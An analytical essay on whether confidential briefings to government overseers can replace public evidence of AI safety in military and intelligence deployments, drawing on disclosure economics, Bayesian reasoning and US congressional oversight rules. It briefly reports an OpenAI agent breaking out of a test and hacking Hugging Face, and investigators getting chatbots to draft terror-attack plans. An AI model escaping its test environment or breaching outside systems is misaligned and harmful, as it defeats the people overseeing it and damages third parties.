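# Can private attestation to government overseers substitute for public evidence of AI deployment safety?

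## What is private attestation, and what would it have to do to replace public evidence?

Private attestation is a confidential statement to a government overseer that a system is safe or lawful, while the evidence stays out of public view. In artificial intelligence, the issue is most acute when companies supply models to armed forces and intelligence agencies. For example, a company might install a large language model (software that reads and writes text, like that behind ChatGPT) on a defence ministry's classified network, where analysts use it to sort intelligence reports and draft plans. A newspaper asks whether the model makes dangerous mistakes and whether the ministry could use it against the country's own citizens. The company replies that it cannot discuss the details, but that officials and legislators with security clearances know them and are satisfied. The reply may be true,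 but people without clearances still have to decide how much they can conclude from it.

Several American arrangements of 2026 partly resemble private attestation. In February, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network but released only parts of the contract, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on the company's next models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). By August, the White House had finalised a confidential, voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part,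 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman called the review of one OpenAI model "productive", but the public can learn little from that about what the reviewers found.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, because those details could help an attacker. Other material is commercially sensitive or means little to non-specialists. Publishing everything is therefore unrealistic, and the practical choice is between ways for the people who hold the evidence to assure the people who don't.

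### The forms of assurance

Here, an overseer is a public body entitled to receive confidential information, such as a legislative committee, a regulator or a government testing institute. An outsider is anyone who is affected by a deployment or trying to judge it, but has no access to the confidential evidence. Public evidence means data, methods, documents or findings that people outside both the company and the government can read and check. A press release announcing that a model passed rigorous tests doesn't meet this definition, because readers can't use it to check the claim.

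A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It only produces information, though people often talk about evaluations as if they were a form of assurance. The results might appear in a public report, be presented in a closed briefing (a meeting whose contents overseers may not freely repeat), or not be shared at all. A developer that says only "we tested it" has not said which of these happened.

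A third-party audit sends the evidence to an independent body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. Auditors would do both, with deep access to non-public information. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version. The proposal also grades audits by how far they rely on the company's word, using a four-step scale called the AI Assurance Levels.

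| Form of assurance | Who examines the evidence | What reaches an outsider | What the outsider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private attestation | An overseer, as far as the company or agency shows it | Word that a briefing took place, sometimes that the overseer is content | The choice of what to show, and the overseer's skill, independence and candour |
| Third-party audit | An auditor bound by confidentiality | A summary or redacted report | The auditor's skill, independence and access |
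| Public evidence | Anyone with the ability | The data, methods or documents themselves | That the published material is genuine and complete |

Information is lost along each of these routes. In the opening example, the testers might write a long report, company staff might turn it into slides, and the legislators might hear an hour's talk about the slides. The newspaper's readers get one sentence. Somebody chose what to leave out at every step, and the readers can't see those choices. Publication doesn't fully solve this. Brundage and colleagues complain that what companies publish rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

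### What the assurance is about

"It's safe" can stand for at least four claims, and good evidence for one may be no evidence at all for another.

One claim is that the model behaves as intended. When Altman announced the Pentagon deal, he promised technical safeguards to ensure that OpenAI's models "behave as they should" (NDTV Profit, *Pentagon Taps OpenAI After Kicking Off Anthropic From US Defence Systems*, 2026). Evaluations under conditions close to real use would support this claim by showing, for example, how often the model misreads a report or invents a source. But the claim also depends on whose intentions count. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported, based on a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that almost never declined an instruction would be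 behaving as its customer intended, and a citizen could reasonably find that alarming.

Whether the safeguards resist misuse is a separate question, because a model can be reliable with ordinary users and still give way to a determined one. The safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers measure how well these hold by trying to break them and counting how often they succeed. The case for secrecy is strongest here, because a full account of how a safeguard failed is also a set of instructions for defeating it.

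Claims about agreed limits on use, such as a ban on domestic surveillance, concern the agency's conduct more than the software. The contract shows that a limit exists and how much its wording permits, but only records of use or an observer can establish whether the agency respects it. That evidence builds up after deployment, so no test before release could supply it.

The last claim is that the decision to deploy was lawful. The evidence for it is legal reasoning about which statute gives the authority and how government lawyers read that statute. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes", so how much it permits depends on that reading. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CBS News in discussing the hidden testing framework that the public has a right to know how the government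 interprets the law. Legality has to be shown separately from the other claims, because a model can be reliable without its use being lawful, and vice versa.

An assurance that sounds general may cover only part of this. A committee of lawyers might have reviewed the legal basis carefully without asking about the filters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI, but the audits they propose focus on the developer, and they say high-risk settings also need their own assessments. Even an excellent audit of the company in the opening example would not establish what the ministry does with the model.

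### Who is asking

A citizen wants to know whether officials acting in her name have good reasons, and whom to hold responsible if they don't. Test scores wouldn't help her much with that. The law professor Ashley Deeks points out in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2019) that agencies publish their reasons for a rule so that the people it affects can assess it. For AI, the citizen similarly needs to know the rules, the reasons and who is responsible. Much of that could be public even when the tests are not. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made this distinction in commenting on the White House framework in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. He accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark (the set of tests) but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

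That bargain wouldn't work for an independent researcher. She needs the benchmark, or enough of it to run a comparable test, along with the conditions of the original test and both the failures and the successes. Without these, she has only a verdict of "passed" and can't tell whether the result would hold up in a different setting.

Customers are in some ways easier to satisfy. Unlike the ministry in the opening example, which is a customer with inside access, a hospital thinking of buying the same model is an outsider. It has to decide whether to rely on the product for a particular job, and it may be happy to leave the checking to someone competent. Brundage and colleagues compare this to cloud computing, where standardised assurance reports helped the technology spread. An audit would also help the hospital show, if something went wrong, that it had taken reasonable care. The hospital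 could also sign a confidentiality agreement and see more than the public does, or buy from another supplier. News that cleared legislators are content with a military deployment is of little use to the hospital, because its staff will use the model for quite different work.

Foreign governments are in the most awkward position, because the overseers who attend the briefings answer to another country's voters and the promises may not cover foreigners at all. The surveillance clause that OpenAI added to its Pentagon agreement in March protects "U.S. persons and nationals", so the Pentagon could comply with it fully without reassuring people in other countries. A government with its own testing institute can try to examine a model directly, but it may need somebody else's permission. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until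 it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

### Two meanings of "substitute"

Private attestation could replace public evidence either by giving outsiders good reason to believe the safety claim or by giving officials enough knowledge and power to stop a bad deployment, whatever outsiders believe.

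An oversight arrangement can be good at stopping bad deployments without giving outsiders any reason to believe that deployments are safe. Suppose a ministry's inspector in one country reads every log, discovers that the model invents sources, and quietly forces a repair. In another country, the ministry's inspector skims the slides and approves the deployment. Both ministries announce that their inspector is satisfied. The first country is safer, but its citizens have no way to know that.

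Some evidence suggests that confidential checking is useful. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the testers found problems which developers then addressed. Those repairs would have protected users even if they had never been made public. Deeks argues similarly that secret reasons can constrain officials and improve their decisions inside a classified process. She presents this as a modest benefit, and it would improve decisions without giving the public anything to read.

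Work on state secrecy also makes these distinctions. In *Congressional Hearing*, a Harvard teaching exercise based on the political theorist Rahul Sagar's work, Bruno (2014) asks students to look for oversight that is effective against abuse, credible as an independent check, and legitimate. Effectiveness is roughly the power to stop a bad deployment, and credibility is much of what outsiders need to believe the overseers. Legitimacy adds the question of whether these particular people have any right to judge on a citizen's behalf, which matters most to the citizen.

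The two senses of "substitute" are connected. If an outsider knew that capable officials had seen everything and would have blocked a dangerous system, the fact that the deployment went ahead would be some evidence that the system was safe. To draw that inference she needs to know about the overseers, and little of that information has to be secret. An enemy would learn little from being told which body received the test results, how many technical staff it has and whether it can order a halt. A columnist at Semafor observed that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods, but accepted that the government might want to keep what it learns about offensive hacking to itself. These views are compatible, and the White House framework falls short if one accepts both, because outsiders can't count on learning even which companies took part.

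### Five conditions

Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, calls people in the overseer's position "secrecy surrogates", meaning actors who check secret government activity on behalf of a public that cannot see it. The familiar ones are congressional committees, courts, and leakers or whistleblowers, and Deeks thinks they provide only limited checks. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes good surrogates as having both the capacity and the incentives to do the job. To do it for AI deployments, the overseer has to get the evidence, understand it, be independent of the people it is checking, have the power to object, and be able to raise its concerns outside the confidential process.

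Overseers can find it hard to get the evidence. A review in the Claremont Review of Books of Sagar's work describes a catch-22 in which spotting an abuse of secrecy requires access to the secret material, and the people under scrutiny usually control that access. After one of OpenAI's agents (models that act with little supervision) broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, two House Democrats wrote to ask for information. OpenAI described its new precautions but left out the log of the hack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. One of the two, Greg Casar, objected in writing. He and his colleague had the company's account of the evidence but could not compare it with the record.

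Even a full set of logs is of limited use to an oversight committee if nobody on it can interpret them. Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that thin staffing, limited expertise and politics already hamper Congress's oversight of secret programmes, and that AI makes oversight harder still because even a system's programmers generally can't trace how it reached a recommendation.

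Overseers can lack independence without being corrupt. In a classified deployment the government is the buyer, and some of its overseers will want the purchase to succeed. Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, adds that lawmakers and judges often defer to the executive because they lack the information to judge what harm disclosure would do. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between industry jobs and audit jobs, but it is harder to write a rule that addresses party loyalty.

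The power to object varies widely between jurisdictions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, contrasts the letter that Congress received with the power that officials in Brussels have had since August to order a model off the EU market. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee they would halt or withdraw a model if the security services or UK AISI showed it to be dangerous, though both warned that they don't always control models that other firms host. The companies' promise is weaker than a power held by officials. Informal leverage can also run out, because the newer surrogates that Deeks describes, such as technology companies and foreign allies, can check the executive only while it needs their cooperation.

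Deeks argues that these newer surrogates have an advantage over leakers because they can challenge the executive without disclosing classified information. An overseer could similarly announce publicly that it has an unresolved objection, without describing it. If the rules forbid even that, the overseer may still stop a bad deployment in private, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it is silent because it approves or because the rules require it.

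## How much should a private assurance change an outsider's mind?

An outsider usually knows only that overseers received a briefing and that she has heard no objection. The overseers may have approved of what they saw, but they may also have missed a problem, noticed it and kept quiet, or objected in a way that never reached her. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much this silence should change her mind.

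The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Somebody who is 80% confident that a system is safe has odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and an outsider's confidence should not change. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls such evidence neutral. One of his examples of good news is a period in which a system with an unknown failure rate runs without failing. A period without failures should encourage only people who would have heard about a failure.

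### What the overseers' silence is worth

Suppose for now that overseers never object to a safe system. If the system is unsafe, three things have to happen before the outsider hears an objection. The overseer has to detect the problem (probability d), be willing to object after detecting it (probability w), and object in a way that outsiders hear about (probability v). She therefore hears an objection with probability d·w·v, and hears nothing with probability 1 − d·w·v. Silence is certain if the system is safe, so:

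likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − d·w·v)

The values in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any real committee or agency. Each row starts from 80% confidence.

| Arrangement | d | w | v | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 81.5% |
| Weak oversight, but outsiders hear every objection | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 85% |
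| Flawless overseer whom outsiders seldom hear | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 85% |
| Strong oversight | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 90% |

When oversight is weak, hearing that overseers have not objected should increase an outsider's confidence that a deployment is safe by one and a half percentage points, which is too little to affect most decisions.

The three probabilities multiply, so the product can't be larger than the smallest of them, and the smallest is usually the one most worth improving. In the weak arrangement, the smallest is v, the probability that the outsider would hear an objection. Making every objection audible would raise her confidence to 85%, compared with 83% for perfect detection alone and 82.5% for perfect willingness to object alone. If the overseers can never let an objection show, v is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, so their silence should not change her confidence, however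 good they are. The value of a private assurance therefore depends heavily on what legislators are allowed to say after a closed briefing.

A deployment that goes ahead is also evidence if the overseer could have halted it. If every objection stopped the deployment, an outsider would learn as much from seeing the system run as from hearing every objection. So v should be the chance that an objection changes anything an outsider can see.

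Real overseers also raise false alarms. A legislator might misread a test result, or object because the other political party signed the contract. If safe systems draw a visible objection with probability f, the likelihood ratio for silence becomes (1 − f) / (1 − d·w·v). Under weak oversight, silence raises confidence only to 80.7% when f is 5%, and does not raise it when f is 9%. False alarms matter little under strong oversight, where silence still raises confidence to just under 90%.

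False alarms matter more when somebody objects. Without them, a single objection would prove the system unsafe. With f at 5%, an objection lowers confidence from 80% to 69% under weak oversight and to 26% under strong oversight. An objection should therefore worry people most under strong oversight, which is also where silence is most reassuring.

Outsiders have to do this calculation separately for each safety claim because d varies so much between claims. A committee of lawyers might have a 70% chance of noticing an unlawful use and a 10% chance of noticing that the model's safeguards are easy to defeat. With w and v both at 0.9, the committee's silence would raise an outsider's confidence from 80% to 90% on legality, but only to 81% on the safeguards. A company that says "Congress has been briefed" encourages people to apply the 90% figure to every safety claim.

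The outsider's initial confidence matters too. Someone who began at 20% would reach 37% under strong oversight, which is a real change, but she would still think the system is probably unsafe. Several overseers are better than one, though not always by much. Three committees under weak oversight would together raise confidence from 80% to 84% if their chances of missing a problem were independent. If all three saw the same slides, they would probably miss the same problems, and the second and third would add little.

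### The company's silence

Like the overseers, the company is keeping quiet. It has test results that it hasn't published, and a well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, implies that its audience should assume the worst about them.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why a seller who can't lie will reveal what he knows. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the label may be vague but can't be false. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he prints the true number. Grossman shows that the argument holds even for a monopolist who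 will never meet the buyer again and so has the strongest temptation to mislead.

Suppose AI companies know how often their models comply with dangerous requests. A company with a failure rate of 2% would publish it so that nobody mistook it for a company at 10%. The company at 10% would then publish so that nobody mistook it for one at 30%, and so on. Only the worst company would have nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders could tell from its silence that it was the worst. If this worked, nobody would need a disclosure law, because companies would publish to avoid outsiders assuming the worst about them.

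The argument requires claims to be true and easy to check, which are demanding conditions. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A failure rate on a public test is at least somewhat like the diamond's weight. "Our safeguards are robust," the sort of sentence that tends to come out of a closed briefing, is much more like the doctor's claim.

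The audience also has to know that the seller has the information. Apple sellers can count their apples, but an AI developer may not have run a particular test, and an outsider can't easily tell a company with a bad result from one with no result. Milgrom proves a similar theorem about a salesman and a buyer, and says that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't verify that statement when an AI company makes it, and overseers often can't either.

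Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, which is closer to the position of legislators with limited time. If the salesman has N facts and the buyer can absorb k of them, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side has reason to abandon) in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes that the other facts are no better than the worst one he heard. A committee that sees ten good test results should assume the same about the results it does not see. It should also ask how many tests there were, because ten good results out of twelve are much more reassuring than ten out of two hundred.

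### An innocent reason to say nothing

The unravelling argument fails when results are classified, because an honest company with excellent results may be unable to publish them, and a company with terrible results can then give the same excuse for its silence.

In the accounting paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His answer relies on investors being unsure whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. When an AI deployment is classified, outsiders are instead unsure whether the company is free to speak, so a company with bad news can pass for one that isn't allowed to speak in much the same way.

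Bayes' rule can show how much protection this gives. Suppose that unsafe companies never publish, that safe companies publish whenever they are allowed to, and that secrecy rules prevent a fraction c of the safe companies from doing so. The likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe, given a company's silence, is then c. If the rules prevent one safe company in ten from publishing, silence should reduce an outsider's confidence that a company is safe from 80% to 29%. If they prevent nine in ten, her confidence should fall only to 78%, so silence that would be damning in an ordinary market is very weak evidence when nearly every company has to be silent.

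Outsiders should therefore judge each omission separately. A company has good reason to withhold the prompts that got weapons advice out of a model, but little reason to hide how many tests it ran or who received the results. For facts of the second kind, c is low, and outsiders should trust a company somewhat less if it withholds them, even if it withholds real secrets in the same sentence.

Who imposed the secrecy also matters. If the government classified the results over the company's protests, the company's silence isn't evidence against the company, though it may be evidence about the government, which as the buyer could have its own reasons for avoiding embarrassment. If the company never asked to publish anything, the unravelling argument regains some force, but outsiders rarely learn whether it asked.

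People don't seem to be very good at inferring bad news from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, who then had to act on what they had been given. Both sides also stated their beliefs about the other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. According to the unravelling argument, receivers' scepticism should have pushed all but the worst-placed senders to disclose. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing, so bad news hurt senders less than it should have.

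The two sides' beliefs explain why this can persist. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, which suggests they sincerely misjudged what silence meant.

Receivers made the mistake when they lacked repeated feedback, which is worrying for classified AI. Shoppers eventually find out what they bought, but citizens may wait decades to learn what a classified test showed, if they ever do, so they have few chances to discover that they have been too trusting. A laboratory game can't establish how voters or journalists would interpret a real company's silence, and some of them already distrust AI companies. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that public suspicion will force companies to be open.

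### Telling the overseer and telling the public

The unravelling argument applies to claims that somebody can check, but much of what a company tells its overseers may be what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice, commit the speaker to nothing and can't be verified. They are credible only if the speaker has no incentive to lie.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies how this incentive changes when a second audience is listening. In the model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in, and each audience acts on what it believes. The sender's gain from being truthful with an audience is how much better off the sender is if that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. A private claim can be credible if this gain is positive in both states. A public claim can be credible only if the gains from the two audiences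 add up to at least zero in each state.

In these three illustrative cases, the sender is an AI company, the audiences are an overseer and the public, and the two states are "safe" and "unsafe". Each pair of numbers gives the company's gain from being honest in the safe state, then in the unsafe state.

| What the overseer does | Gain from honesty with the overseer | Gain from honesty with the public | Total when speaking publicly | Where the company can be credible |
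|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps to fix problems | +1, +1 | +3, −3 | +4, −2 | Only in private, to the overseer |
| Punishes concealment severely | +1, +5 | +3, −3 | +4, +2 | In private to the overseer, and in public |
| Cancels the purchase if the model is unsafe | +2, −2 | +3, −3 | +5, −5 | Nowhere |

The first row is the strongest case for closed briefings. The company would admit a fault to an overseer who helps to fix it, but would lie if the public were listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the presence of the second audience prevents honest communication with the first. They compare it to letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the candidate will read them, and to summit meetings, where the participants might only posture if the talks were public.

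Even in the subversion case, the outsider gains nothing directly. Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to tell one audience the truth in private and leave the other uninformed. The public would have to see the overseer react before it could infer anything.

The other two rows are less favourable to secrecy. In the second, the overseer's penalties are large enough to keep the company honest even in public, so a private meeting only deprives the public of a statement it could have believed. The third may be closest to a military sale, where the overseer's own department wants to buy a working product and the company wants to be paid. The company then wants everyone to think the model is safe whether or not it is, so its assurance is worthless both in public and in private, and the overseer needs evidence.

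A public statement to two audiences can be credible even when a private statement to either would not be. A defence ministry may want a model that seldom refuses, as the Pentagon did when it asked for "minimal refusal rates", while citizens may want one with firm limits. In separate conversations, a company is tempted to tell each side what it wants to hear. When it speaks to both at once, the two temptations conflict and can cancel out. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works only if, whatever the truth is, the company gains at least as much with one audience by being honest as it loses with the other.

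The company may prefer to say nothing publicly. If the ministry already assumes that the model is obliging and the public already assumes that it is careful, silence preserves both impressions. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who says nothing so that both will stay. They note that a sender in this position might refuse to speak publicly but still be willing to make private statements, and that those statements would be meaningless.

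Farrell and Gibbons prove that if a sender would be honest with each audience separately, it can be honest with both together. But that result depends on there being only two states. McLean gave the sender three possible types in a 2008 master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, and found cases in which the sender can convey information privately but no public statement is credible. AI systems come in many more than three degrees of safety, so the theory doesn't show that openness is always at least as good for honesty as privacy.

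The model ignores reputation and assumes that nobody can check a claim, but overseers of AI companies can sometimes demand records, and lying to officials can carry penalties. Reputation, access to records and penalties make a company's private word more reliable than cheap talk, at least to the overseer. The model also treats the two audiences as separate parties with their own decisions to make, but an overseer is supposed to act for the public. If the overseer identifies with the company instead, an honest briefing won't help outsiders much.

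Farrell and Gibbons end by asking, but not answering, what a listener should infer when a speaker tells her something privately that he could have said in public. For AI, the reasoning about innocent silence suggests a partial answer. The listener should infer little from the choice to speak privately if a need for secrecy plausibly explains it, but if the claim contains nothing sensitive, she should suspect that it wouldn't have held up to public scrutiny.

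### Why a certifier might only say "passed"

Besides staying silent or objecting, the overseer could announce that a system has passed. Economic theory gives a reason to expect such verdicts to reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed certifiers that discover a product's quality and then choose how much to tell buyers. In the class of markets he considers, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether the product meets a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

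A certifier can earn more by issuing vague certificates. Suppose three sellers have products worth 40, 70 and 100, and buyers treat anything without a certificate as worthless. The certifier knows each product's value but has to charge every seller the same fee. If its certificates state the exact value, it can charge 40 and serve all three sellers for a total of 120, or charge 70 and serve two of them for 140. If its certificates state only that a product passed, buyers will pay the average value of 70 for any certified product, so the certifier can charge all three sellers 70 and collect 210.

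According to *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on certification, certifiers that award pass/fail labels to products, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential. The paper contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives exact figures for energy use and expected cost.

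Lizzeri's explanation doesn't fit government overseers well, because a legislative committee doesn't charge companies a fee and a testing institute isn't trying to maximise its profits. Overseers may still give one-word verdicts, because secrecy rules forbid more, because companies won't cooperate otherwise, or because a vague statement is harder to prove wrong later. The model fits better when a company pays a private auditor, though that raises separate questions about the auditor's independence. In either case, an outsider who hears "passed" needs to know what the standard was. If nearly every system passes, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however carefully the testers worked.

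It also matters who asked for the check. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certification that the seller buys with certification that the buyer buys. Buyers can infer that a seller who could have obtained a certificate but didn't had something to hide, but they can't infer anything about quality from a missing certificate if getting one was up to the buyer. A missing test result should therefore count against an AI company that could easily have requested the test, and much less against one that was waiting for a government agency to select it for testing.

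A certifier that cares about the public might design its tests differently from one that seeks profit. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-seeking certifier does best when some sellers learn their quality and others remain uninformed. As in Dye's theory, buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller is uninformed or hiding bad news, so the market gets only part of the information. A regulator who wanted transparency would choose a less precise test that gives the market more information. For AI, a rough score that testers can publish may be more useful to outsiders than a detailed one that must stay confidential.

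Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Government testers don't compete for fees, but a second institute that could publish its own findings would make it riskier for the first to pass a bad system or say too little about a good one. Both institutes would need access to the model, and one government can interfere with another's tests. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers.

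## What can a legislative committee learn in a closed briefing, and what may it say afterwards?

When a company says Congress has been briefed, it usually means somebody spoke to a committee. Committees differ in how much they have a right to hear and in what their members can do about it.

The Senate and House intelligence committees have the strongest legal claim to the government's secrets. Sections 3091 to 3093 of Title 50 of the US Code require the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and to report illegal ones promptly. Agency heads have a similar duty and must supply material that the committees request, although they may take account of the need to protect sensitive sources and methods. The armed services committees and the subcommittees that write the defence budget learn about military programmes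 under other laws, one of which requires the Pentagon to report a sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours. Other committees, such as those for homeland security, can receive classified briefings but have no comparable right to know about intelligence work.

The most detailed rules concern covert action, meaning operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. The other committee members then get only a general description. The president can also act first and report afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law doesn't define.

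These duties fall on the government, not its suppliers. If the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a language model to choose which foreign communications to intercept, the intelligence committees should hear about it. But these sections don't require the model's developer to show the committees how often the model failed a test. If an army planner uses the same model to draft a supply schedule, that probably isn't an intelligence activity. "Congress has been briefed" could therefore mean either that the executive gave a legally required notice or that a company voluntarily gave a presentation to an interested committee.

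Whoever gives the briefing decides what to show, and a committee can ask for more only if it knows there is more. The majority party also largely controls who asks the questions. In November 2026, House Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from a closed session with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about how advanced chips had reached China. Only four lawmakers were due to question him. Solender and Curi (2026), in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*, reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, had wanted to attend and thought its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to question Huang. Republicans replied that the committee would hold its own classified hearing, and its chairman warned that secrets could come out in an unclassified session. According to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee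 Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), a Democratic spokesperson said the chairman had not yet formally requested that hearing.

### Notes, staff and technical help

Members of Congress have access to secrets because of their office, without the vetting that a security clearance requires, though House members must first swear not to disclose them. Their staff do need clearances, so a member who hears something technical can discuss it only with the few aides who hold the right one. Notes from a classified session normally stay in secure rooms. By custom, the Gang of Eight attend their briefings without staff, take no notes away and don't discuss what they heard with colleagues. A senator who learns in such a meeting that a model "passed red-teaming" (testing by people who try to make it fail) therefore has no aide or colleague to ask what counted as a pass.

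Members also have to attend the briefings. In 2013, House Intelligence Committee chairman Mike Rogers complained that "very few members" accepted his invitations to quarterly staff briefings on counterterrorism, according to a news report excerpted by the national security blog emptywheel (2013).

In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent scientific advice. Members now rely partly on outside experts. In September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark and with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face hack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). These experts can explain how models tend to fail, but they can't interpret classified results they haven't seen.

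The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, can run its own tests. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that government investigators got all four of the most-used AI platforms to draft proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States. Anyone can try a public chatbot, but the investigators would need the Pentagon's cooperation to test the version on a classified network.

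### What an alarmed member can do

A senator who leaves a closed briefing convinced that a deployment is dangerous has several options, but most require other people's votes.

| Option | Whose agreement she needs | What outsiders see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question officials and ask for documents | Nobody's, but a subpoena usually needs the chair or a majority | Nothing, unless she announces it | Officials can delay or give partial answers |
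| Withhold money | Both chambers, plus the president or enough votes to override a veto | Often little, because details of intelligence spending are classified | The cut may also stop useful work |
| Change the law | The same | The text of the law | She has to argue for it without citing the secret facts |
| Vote to publish under Senate Resolution 400 | A committee majority, and the full Senate if the president objects | The information itself | A fight with the president, and perhaps less candour from agencies afterwards |
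| Reveal it in a speech in Congress | Nobody's | Whatever she says | Punishment by her own chamber, and any harm from the disclosure |

Sending a company questions takes a committee little effort, but the company can easily evade them. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face hack and complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He also invited Altman to a public hearing on 30 September, but an invitation, unlike a subpoena, has no legal force. Hawley told the hearing that Altman had declined, according to Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

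Senators have more leverage over a nominee who needs their confirmation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Nomination of Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the record of a public hearing for the incoming head of the NSA, includes written questions from before and after the hearing. A senator could use questions like these to put an official's AI policy on the public record without revealing anything secret.

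Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, gives the Senate a way to publish classified information against the president's wishes. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest and notifies the president. It may publish after five days unless the president objects personally in writing and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest. If the president objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and decides.

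No public record shows the Senate ever completing this procedure to override a president. When the committee wanted to publish a summary of its report on CIA interrogations in 2014, it instead sent the text to the White House for declassification and spent months negotiating over redactions. The House committee used a similar rule in 2018 to release a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, but President Trump approved the release, so that case doesn't show what would happen if a president refused. The procedure may still give the committee some bargaining power, because officials know it exists. But outsiders can't assume that the committee would use it to release an AI model's test results.

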